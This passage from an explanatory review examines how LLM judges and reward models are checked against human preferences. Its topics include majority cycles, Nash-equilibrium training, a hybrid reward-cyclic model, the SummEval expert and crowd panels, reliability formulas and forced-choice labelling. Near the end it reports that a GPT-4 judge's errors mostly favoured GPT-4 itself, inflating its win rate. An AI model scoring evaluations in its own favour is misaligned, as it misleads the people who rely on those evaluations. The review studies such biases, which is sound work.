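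Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the expected cycle rate falls from 16% to 9.3%. Errors that the judges share remain. Combining judges can also introduce cycles, because the majority preferences of three transitive judges can form a cycle, just as those of three transitive people can. PGED therefore needs its second step even when every judge is transitive.

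The method is guaranteed to be able to recover the true preference structure. This is helpful when a true order exists, as with answers to a mathematics problem. If people disagree because they want different things, their preferences may contain cycles that an acyclic graph leaves out.

### Why majority cycles may be common

Liu and colleagues proved that no reward model can represent a majority cycle, and they treat cycles as an expected feature of group preferences. The population's preferences still conflict after a developer filters such a cycle out of the data.

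Their argument that cycles are likely assumes a model of how raters differ. Each rater independently draws a strict ranking of all the answers. Every answer has a positive weight, and the rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, and picks again from the rest. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or 33%, and the order C, B, A has probability 1/6 × 2/5, or 7%.

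If the weights stay within fixed limits and there are at least three raters, then for n answers

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as answers are added.

A large set of answers can contain a cycle even when most of its triples are transitive, however. When three raters rank at random, only 5.6% of triples form a majority cycle. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so on average 6.7 would be cyclic and the other 94% transitive. A reward model that cannot match the majority on every pair could still match it on most. The theorem also assumes that every rater is transitive, so it cannot be used to estimate how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

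Some cycles do not affect which answer is best, so a developer who wants only the best answer can ignore them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%. But an answer that beats all the others becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

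### Choosing without a ranking

If there is no overall winner, a developer can keep the cycle instead of ranking the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to using reward models. Two language models compete to produce the answer that more people would prefer, and training aims for an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing how often it gives each answer.

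Suppose that A beats B with 60% of votes, B beats C with 70% and C beats A with 80%. The winning margins are 20, 40 and 60 points. At equilibrium, the probability of giving each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two:

- **A:** 40/120, or 33%
- **B:** 60/120, or 50%
- **C:** 20/120, or 17%

Against this mixture, no answer wins more than half the time on average. For example, A gains 20 points half the time and loses 60 points a sixth of the time, so its average gain is zero. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to choose that answer every time.

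*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to evaluation. Its method, NashEval, estimates an equilibrium for each context, such as a task or a user group, and reports every model with a positive probability as a winner. In the example above, all three would be winners. The method attributes cycles to differences between people, without assuming that anyone is inconsistent. Separating contexts also avoids cycles that arise only from pooling different tasks. But each context has comparisons for only some models, so NashEval must estimate the missing comparisons, and chance errors in those estimates could create a false cycle.

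### Cycles that a coarse model cannot see

A reward model can show few cycles because it misses differences between answers. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers described by two yes-or-no features. The first has only feature one, the second only feature two, and the third has both. People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time.

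A model that uses only feature one cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, so it must give them the same score and predict an even split, although people favour the third by two to one. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three answers, but its scores still cannot reproduce the cycle, because the log odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, while differences between scores must sum to zero.

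Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's excess error is the sum of two losses, one from failing to distinguish answers and one from forcing them into an order. A more detailed representation reduces the first and tends to increase the second. They found this pattern in three real preference datasets, covering jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

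A judge may also become more transitive because it no longer detects distinctions that matter to people. Yu and colleagues report that the judge trained on their filtered data became better at distinguishing models, which counts against that explanation in their case.

### A score and a cyclic term

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a model that keeps both an overall order and the cycles. Its hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) predicts

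log odds of x over y = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y).

Here r is an ordinary score, and c depends on the pair and changes sign when x and y swap places. It has the same role as the term k(x, y) in the earlier account of rater biases. In the simplest version, the model also places each answer at an angle on a circle, and, leaving aside a scaling factor that depends on the prompt,

c(x, y) = sin(angle of y − angle of x).

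If answers A, B and C have equal scores and sit at 0°, 120° and 240°, each leads the next by sin 120°, or 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A about 70% of the time each. If A's score rises by 1, C's lead over A becomes 0.87 − 1 = −0.13. A then beats both B and C more often than not, which removes the cycle.

The circle alone cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three answers in a cycle, so a score is also needed. An answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the answers in a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Adding more circles helps in some cases, but giving the fourth answer a high enough score always works.

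### A cyclic part without a cycle

A model can have a cyclic part even when the preferences it describes are transitive. The transitive part consists of the differences between the answers' average log odds, where each answer is averaged against all the answers, counting zero against itself. The remainder is the cyclic part. For example, if the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C, the preferences are transitive and the averages are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The transitive part is then 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

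| Pair | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A, but it is too small to overcome A's lead over C. It would have to exceed 1 to create a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) likewise note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that if their statistical test detects a cyclic part, the preferences are likely, but not certain, to be intransitive. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also separates a transitive part from a cyclic one and defines intransitivity by whether the resulting probabilities fit an order.

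HRC does not cleanly separate transitive from cyclic preferences either. Its cyclic term contains no transitive information only if the answers' positions average to the centre of the circle, (0, 0). In one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51), and the paper acknowledges that the cyclic term may have captured part of the ordinary ranking.

### Evidence from human data

The evidence that HRC captures cycles comes from constructed data. The researchers built cycles of three answers in the same way as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and added a fourth answer that was better than all three. During training, the models' accuracy rose from 50% to about 75%, paused, then rose towards 100%. We would expect 75% from a model that had learned only which answer was best, because it would get the three pairs with that answer right and half of the other three by chance. HRC learned faster than a model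 with only the cyclic term and reached higher accuracy. These results show only that HRC can represent such cycles.

The researchers also trained HRC on a large collection of preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick out good answers from a set.

| Base model | Score only | Cyclic term only, best version | HRC, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
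| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The gains over the better alternative are 1.23 and 0.85 points. Changing one setting of HRC at a time, such as the limit on the score, moved its average by −1.14 to +0.58 points, so gains of this size are weak evidence for the cyclic term. RewardBench 2 labels answers as valid or invalid, and such labels cannot form a cycle, so a better result on this benchmark may come from a more flexible model.

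The paper then used HRC to train a language model over three rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base for HRC, the best schedule gave the cyclic term no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third. The trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when the ordinary score and the cyclic term both had full weight throughout. Schedules that emphasised the cyclic term early had lower win rates, of 37.3% to 40.2%. This suggests that the ordinary score contributed more than the cyclic term.

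LLM judges decided those win rates. One person checked one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, by comparing 500 pairs of answers, and agreed with it on 442 (88.4%). This supports using the judge to pick the better answer in a pair, but it does not test whether human preferences are cyclic or whether HRC predicts the cycles.

A direct test would compare how well models with and without a cyclic term predict new human votes on the same sets of answers, much as Hopkins and May did for translation systems. For chatbot answers, the test would also need repeated votes by the same people, because a cyclic term that predicts a group's votes may reflect only differences among the group's members.

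## SummEval: one judge, two human panels

Human labels without cycles can still be poor ground truth. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM judge score 1,600 news summaries that two panels of people had already scored. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

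Both panels scored each summary instead of choosing between pairs, so this case can't show whether pairwise judgements form cycles. It is relevant to the use of human judgements as ground truth in general.

### The two panels

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

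- **Coherence:** whether the sentences form an organised whole.
- **Consistency:** whether the facts match the article.
- **Fluency:** whether each sentence is well written.
- **Relevance:** whether the summary includes only the important information.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls SummEval a key reference for validating LLM judges.

All three experts had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had to be in the US, the UK or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks. They earned about $12 an hour. Both panels had the same instructions and saw the article with five summaries at a time.

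The experts also had a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and reviewed those that differed by more than two points. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers had only one round and reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first-round agreement.

Fabbri and colleagues had already found almost no correlation between the panels' average scores. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues think the crowdworkers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. They used only the experts' scores to test automatic metrics.

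### The judge against each panel

Narayanan's main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters. Its score for a summary was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, if it assigned 50% each to 4 and 5, the score was 4.5. The table shows Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

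| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, so the judge's weaknesses do not explain its low correlation with the crowd. From the smallest judge model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, although not at every step, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

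The correlation between one crowdworker's scores and the average of the other four was about 0.62. It would have been near zero if the crowdworkers had scored at random, so their scores were not just noise.

Narayanan tested two other explanations. Fabbri and colleagues had suggested that the crowdworkers' overall impression of a summary influenced all four of their scores, like the halo effect in HUMAINE. But the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores, so the panels' general impressions differed too. Length did not explain the crowd's scores either, since its correlations with them were between −0.01 and 0.09.

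### What the scores varied with

A benchmark like SummEval is meant to show which systems write better summaries. Narayanan therefore measured how much of the variance in the scores came from differences between the systems' averages (η², or eta squared). This share would be 100% if the systems' scores differed but each system got the same score every time, and 0% if all systems had the same average. The same calculation for articles shows whether raters scored the summaries of some articles higher, as a group, than those of others.

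| Scores from | Variance linked to the system | Variance linked to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6% to 1.2% | 11% to 16% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

Chance alone produces some differences between the systems' averages. For 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, the share expected by chance is 15/1,599, or 0.9%. The crowd's shares were statistically indistinguishable from this, so a ranking based on the crowd's scores would have been largely arbitrary. The experts' scores did separate the systems, with average coherence ranging from 2.28 to 4.18.

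Narayanan recommends this calculation as an easy check on human labels, but passing it does not show that the labels measure quality. Differences between systems accounted for 34% of the variance in summary length (on a logarithmic scale), so a rater who scored summaries by length alone would pass the check more easily than the experts did on average.

### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

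The usual check on human labels is their reliability. For scores, this is the share of the variance that comes from differences the raters agree on, rather than from individual error. Let V be the variance from those shared differences and E the variance from one rater's errors. The reliability of one rater is then

R₁ = V / (V + E).

Averaging the scores of k raters with independent errors reduces the error variance to E/k, so reliability rises to

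Rₖ = V / (V + E/k).

Writing this in terms of R₁ gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

Rₖ = k × R₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × R₁].

Narayanan estimated R₁ from the correlation between two raters on the same panel. One expert had a reliability of 0.559 on coherence, so the average of three experts has a reliability of

3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 1.677 / 2.118 = 0.792.

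One crowdworker had a reliability of 0.493, and the average of five therefore has a reliability of

5 × 0.493 / (1 + 4 × 0.493) = 2.465 / 2.972 = 0.829.

The crowd's average is thus slightly more reliable than the experts', because it has more raters.

The formula works well in practice. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, from which the formula predicts 0.946 for the average of 13. The measured reliability of that average was 0.940.

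### The ceiling on correlation

Errors in human scores also limit how well a judge can appear to perform. Suppose that a perfect judge gives every summary exactly the score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give on average. Its scores have variance V, while the panel's average has variance V + E/k because some error remains. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between the judge and the panel is V, and their correlation is

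V / √[V × (V + E/k)] = √[V / (V + E/k)] = √Rₖ.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling and a way to estimate it when the number of ratings or amount of disagreement varies between items. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a similar limit. On coherence, the ceiling is √0.792 = 0.89 for SummEval's experts and √0.829 = 0.91 for its crowdworkers.

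The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from the judge or from noisy labels. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the program's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.39, and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explained part of the low correlation, but the program still had room to improve.

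### Why both panels pass

By these standards, both of SummEval's panels provide good labels. Dividing the judge's correlation by the ceiling, a common correction for noise, raises its correlation with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64 but leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. Someone who had only the crowd's scores would conclude that the labels were sound and the judge was useless, while someone who had only the experts' scores would conclude that the judge was fairly good.

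The check cannot detect the problem because it compares raters only with others on the same panel. The "true" score in the formula is whatever those raters agree on, and the two panels agreed on different things. Their coherence scores have a correlation of 0.04. Correcting for noise in both panels gives

0.04 / (0.89 × 0.91) = 0.05.

Even with unlimited raters of the same kind on both panels, the correlation between the panels' averages would therefore be only about 0.05. Adding raters makes an average more reliable without changing what it measures.

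Cumlin tested the ceiling by randomly splitting the raters in existing datasets into two groups. In a set of speech recordings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the groups' averages, and the actual correlation was 0.801. Random splitting makes the groups similar, and Cumlin assumes that they have similar biases. SummEval's panels do not satisfy that assumption, so one panel's scores can be highly reliable without matching the other's.

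Labels can therefore be highly reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are meant to measure. The crowd's scores were reliable but not valid for ranking the 16 systems. This does not prove that the experts' scores were valid, and Narayanan concludes only that one panel cannot replace the other.

### What could explain the gap

Narayanan does not identify why the panels differed. Expertise is one possibility, but the panels also followed different procedures. In the second round, an expert who changed a score after seeing a colleague's may have copied the colleague's mistake. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so the second round probably made the experts' scores look more reliable than independent scores would have looked. The ceiling of 0.89 may therefore be too high.

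Properties shared by all 16 summaries of an article, such as the article's subject, can explain only a small part of the crowd's scores, although Narayanan interprets the scores as responses to these properties. On coherence, the article accounted for 12.8% of the variance in the crowd's average scores and the system for 0.6%, but the reliability of 0.829 implies that about 83% of the variance reflects agreement among the crowdworkers. They therefore agreed on large differences between individual summaries, and nobody has explained what those differences were.

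A mistake in the data could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached each set of five crowd scores to a different summary of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their scores would still vary by article. But the scores would have almost no relationship with the system, the summary's length or the experts' scores. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but such a mix-up would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but new crowdworkers could test for one by scoring a sample of the summaries.

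The result also comes from a single dataset. Narayanan examined 13 resources used to validate judges and found that only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual items. Most of the others lacked two identifiable panels that had scored the same items, or had merged the panels' scores. Users cannot detect such a disagreement in a dataset that publishes only one combined label per item.

All of Narayanan's judges came from one model family, but other judges show a similar gap. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models' agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.47 to 0.65, which was 0.41 to 0.97 higher than their agreement with the crowd. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that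 the crowd's scores diverged from the scores of the experts and of three other LLM judges.

Fluency was an exception. Haldar and colleagues found that agreement with the experts, measured by alpha, was −0.38 for Gemma 3 and −0.19 for Qwen 3.5. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the judges usually scored lower. This may be partly because the judges were instructed to penalise capitalisation errors and the summaries were entirely in lower case. Both judges still tended to give higher scores to the summaries that the experts preferred, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Alpha was worse than chance because, unlike rank correlation, it also penalises differences in how generously raters score.

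### Professional and crowd ratings of translations

Researchers had found a similar disagreement in translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT's 2020 contest, using ten sets, some of them by human translators, for each of two language pairs. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the translations from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked the errors in each passage. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor one for one point.

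The table shows where each method ranked the human translations. WMT's own Chinese–English ranking covered only nine of the ten sets.

| Human translation | WMT's scores | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English–German A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English–German P | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
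| Chinese–English A | Not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese–English B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers did not. Linguists had reworded Translation P as much as possible, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

WMT's scores are not a clean test of crowdworkers. Researchers and translators provided the English–German scores, and the crowdworkers who provided the Chinese–English scores compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the original text. The two sets of 0–6 scores allow a better comparison because both groups used the same scale, although each passage had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd.

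On that scale, crowdworkers ranked the systems much as professionals did for English–German (Spearman correlation 0.94) but very differently for Chinese–English (0.33). The English–German professionals also saw larger differences in quality. Their average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31.

The choice of raters changed which automatic metrics looked accurate. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's scores with the professionals' error marks as the ground truth, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with the ranking of machine systems rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English–German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese–English. Almost all the metrics matched the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human scores did, much as Narayanan's judge matched the experts better than the crowd did.

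But this agreement depended on which translations the metrics ranked. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English–German comparison, the metrics' average correlation with the professionals fell to 0.12. The metrics ranked the machine systems much as the professionals did, but they often failed to rank the better human translations above the machine ones.

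## Forced choices and noisy labels: what an agreement score measures

An LLM judge's agreement score depends on which answers raters are allowed to give, as well as on who the raters are. Most validation studies ask raters to pick one answer, even when the raters find two equally defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing this choice can lead developers to select a worse judge.

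### One answer or every acceptable answer

Under forced choice, a rater picks one option. A response set instead records every option the rater finds reasonable. The question "Is this comment toxic?" allows two forced choices, yes and no, but three response sets: yes, no, and both. A rater who finds both answers reasonable must still pick one under forced choice, so the data don't show that the other was also acceptable.

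Suppose that 40% of people choose yes and 60% choose no. If each of them accepts only the answer they chose, 40% accept yes. But if 30% of those who chose no would also have accepted yes, the share is

0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58, or 58%.

The forced choices are identical in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" or "tie".

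Their model separates three reasons why people's forced choices differ. People may interpret the question differently, make careless mistakes, or pick different options from the same response set. In symbols,

o = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the share of people who would mark each response set if they answered carefully, E is the chance of marking a different set by mistake, and F is the chance of picking each option from a set. Researchers usually observe only o, the share of people who chose each option. They cannot calculate θ from o without knowing E and F.

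This can favour the wrong judge. Suppose a website removes a comment if at least half of people would accept the label "toxic". Each judge answers many times, which gives percentages for its answers too.

| | Choose "toxic" when forced | Share of the rest who also accept "toxic" | Accept "toxic" in total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 58% | Remove |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 0% | 40% | Keep |
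| Judge 2 | 20% | 50% | 60% | Remove |

Judge 1 reproduces people's forced choices exactly, so a developer who compared forced choices would select it. Judge 2 makes the same decision as people do.

### How much worse the selected judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets.

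A preprint of the same study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes the experiments with eight of the LLMs. The tasks included rating whether a summary was fluent and whether it was factually consistent. Each LLM answered every question ten times in both formats, which showed how often an LLM that chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of SummEval's summaries, this rate ranged from 10% to 53% across the LLMs. Two LLMs can therefore find the same answers acceptable and still make different forced choices.

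The researchers then picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to filter and estimating how many outputs had a certain property. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. When the judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, however, the same judge did best on both a common agreement measure and the practical test.

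Comparing response sets selected the best judges overall. Developers who already have forced choices can still use them, because asking people to answer 100 items both as forced choices and as response sets worked almost as well. Where only forced choices exist, comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's usually worked better than comparing majority labels.

The human ratings in these experiments were partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted, based on the rates they measured in LLMs. The 31% therefore shows how much worse a selected judge could be, but not how often this happens with real raters.

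For pairwise comparisons, response sets can also remove some cycles. Suppose a rater who ignores small differences finds A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but clearly prefers C to A. If there is no tie option and the rater picks at random in the first two comparisons, they will choose A over B and B over C a quarter of the time, which completes a cycle. With response sets, the rater marks both answers in those comparisons and only C in the third, so there is no cycle. But a rater who definitely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will mark one answer each time, and the cycle will remain.

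### What label errors do to a judge's score

Raters also make mistakes, and these lower the score of even a perfect judge. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that the judge picks it with probability a, and that the rater picks it with probability h. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability ah and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − h). With only two options, two wrong choices are the same choice, so

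agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

The table applies this to raters who are right 80% of the time. The last column uses the majority vote of three such raters, which is right 89.6% of the time.

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two of these raters agree with each other 68% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 74% of the time is more accurate than they are, although its score may look mediocre.

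The last column shows why it is unfair to compare a judge's agreement with the majority to two raters' agreement with each other, as is commonly done. A judge exactly as accurate as a rater agrees with the majority 74% of the time, six points more often than two raters agree with each other, only because the majority makes fewer errors than a single rater. A fair comparison would use how often another rater, who did not vote, agrees with the same majority, which is also 74%.

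Label errors also shrink the differences between judges. The formula can be rewritten as

agreement = (1 − h) + a(2h − 1).

If raters are right 80% of the time, a ten-point increase in a judge's accuracy raises its agreement with them by only six points. If they are right 60% of the time, agreement rises by only two points. In that case, a 90% accurate judge agrees with the raters 58% of the time and an 80% accurate judge agrees 56% of the time, a difference that could easily go undetected with 500 comparisons.

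In principle, a researcher can also work backwards. If two equally accurate raters agree with probability R, then R = h² + (1 − h)², which gives

h = [1 + √(2R − 1)] / 2,

provided that they are right more often than not. An agreement of 68% implies that each rater is right 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 74% of the time must then have an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60, or 90%. The calculation relies entirely on the errors being independent.

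### Shared errors

Judges and raters often make the same mistakes, for example because both favour longer answers or, as in the HUMAINE votes, flattery. Let x be the share of pairs that both get wrong. The share that both get right is then a + h − 1 + x, so

agreement = a + h − 1 + 2x.

If a judge is 90% accurate and a rater is 80% accurate on forced choices between two options, they agree on 70% + 2x of the items, where x is the percentage that both get wrong. If their errors are independent, x is 2% and agreement is 74%. If the rater makes every mistake that the judge makes, x is 10% and agreement rises to 90%, although neither has become more accurate.

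Shared errors can make a less accurate judge score higher than a more accurate one. If a human rater is right 80% of the time, a judge that makes exactly the same errors scores 100% on agreement, while a perfect judge scores 80%. Training a judge to copy human votes pushes it towards sharing the rater's errors.

Errors can coincide without any shared bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose nobody gets the easy half of the pairs wrong, while on the hard half the judge is right 80% of the time and the rater 60%. Their average accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but their agreement is 78% instead of 74%.

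### Pairs with no correct answer

All of these calculations assume that one answer is correct. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B because their tastes differ, nobody has made an error, but the numbers are the same. Two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time, and a judge that always picks A agrees with 80% of people. The judge's score then reflects the size of the majority rather than a ceiling caused by noise.

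As with the HUMAINE votes, repeated judgements would distinguish the two cases. Few studies collect them, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) come close in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two people per pair. Each person chose one answer or expressed no preference and, at another time, scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

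| Comparison | Same result | One favoured A, the other B |
|---|---|---|
| Two people's direct choices | 59% | 19% |
| One person's direct choice and own scores | 60% | 12% |

People's choices matched their own scores about as often as they matched another person's choices, although people outright contradicted their own scores less often than they contradicted each other. The labels therefore depend on the format as well as the rater, and a judge could do well against one set of labels and worse against the other. Scores cannot form a cycle, so anyone with cyclic preferences must contradict their own scores at least once per cycle. But a contradiction can also come from carelessness or a change of standard between the two tasks, so it is weak evidence of a cycle.

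When preferences are cyclic, the agreement formula can give absurd results. Take a large population divided equally among the three orders in Condorcet's panel. Two people drawn at random agree on 5/9 of the comparisons, or 56%. Under the formula, this implies that each person is right 67% of the time, because it counts disagreement between people as error even when each person is consistent. The only judge that gets an accuracy of 100% is one that follows the majority on every pair, which agrees with people 67% of the time but produces a cycle and so cannot rank the answers. The best possible ranking agrees with people 56% of the time and gets an accuracy of 67%.

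### Separating certain items from uncertain ones

If raters disagree more on some items than on others, a single average can hide where the judge goes wrong. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) therefore splits items by how many raters gave the most common label. One of its datasets was MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge, labelled each item 20 times.

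| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement of judge and majority (alpha) | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge agreed with the human majority at least as often as people agreed with each other. But on items where all five people agreed, the judge contradicted them 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the judge appears to match human performance only because of the uncertain items.

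Their simulation of random labels shows how this can happen. When two raters disagree about a choice between two options, any third label must match one of them. On those items, a judge that flips a coin agrees with each rater half the time on average, so it scores higher on agreement than the raters, who never agree with each other.

The split has the opposite bias on unanimous items, where agreement among people is 1.00 because of how the researchers selected them. A fairer comparison would leave out one person, keep the items on which the other four agree, and ask how often the fifth person and the judge match them. The shares in the table are enough to estimate this. Every unanimous item provides five such cases, and the left-out person matches the others in all of them. Every four-to-one item provides one, in which the left-out person is the dissenter. People therefore match the other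 four in

(5 × 0.58) / (5 × 0.58 + 0.25) = 92%

of cases, and the judge matches them in 88%. People are still ahead, but by four points rather than 11.

Unanimous items are still useful because their labels contain less noise. If five raters are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and err independently, a unanimous label is wrong less than one time in a thousand. The judge's agreement with these labels is therefore close to its true accuracy on the unanimous items, although those items are probably easier than the rest, and any bias shared by all five raters would remain in the labels.

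Elangovan and colleagues also examined MT-Bench, a set of human votes on pairs of chatbot conversations. In comparisons of Claude v1 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the GPT-4 judge matched the majority on 16 of the 21 pairs where about two thirds of raters agreed, but on only 8 of the 14 where all raters agreed. These samples are too small to show that the judge generally does worse when raters are unanimous.

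The same data show that the judge with the higher agreement rate can be the worse choice for estimating win rates. The majority of raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 53% of 38 comparisons.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Win rate given to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61% | 74% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50% | 45% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more often, but its errors mostly favoured one side, which in this case was itself. Claude's errors largely cancelled out.

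Which items count as uncertain also depends on how researchers collect the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for pairs on which two people strongly disagreed, using either scores or direct choices, and the two resulting sets of pairs overlapped by only about 25%. With so few raters per item, the format or chance may contribute as much to an "uncertain" label as the answers do.

Splitting items this way cannot identify cycles because it treats each comparison separately. If every rater had the same cyclic preference among three options, all three comparisons would be unanimous and count as certain. A judge with a consistent ranking would contradict at least one of them and appear to have made a clear error. In Condorcet's panel, all three comparisons split two to one, so they would all count as uncertain and the cycle would look like noise.

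### The alternative annotator test

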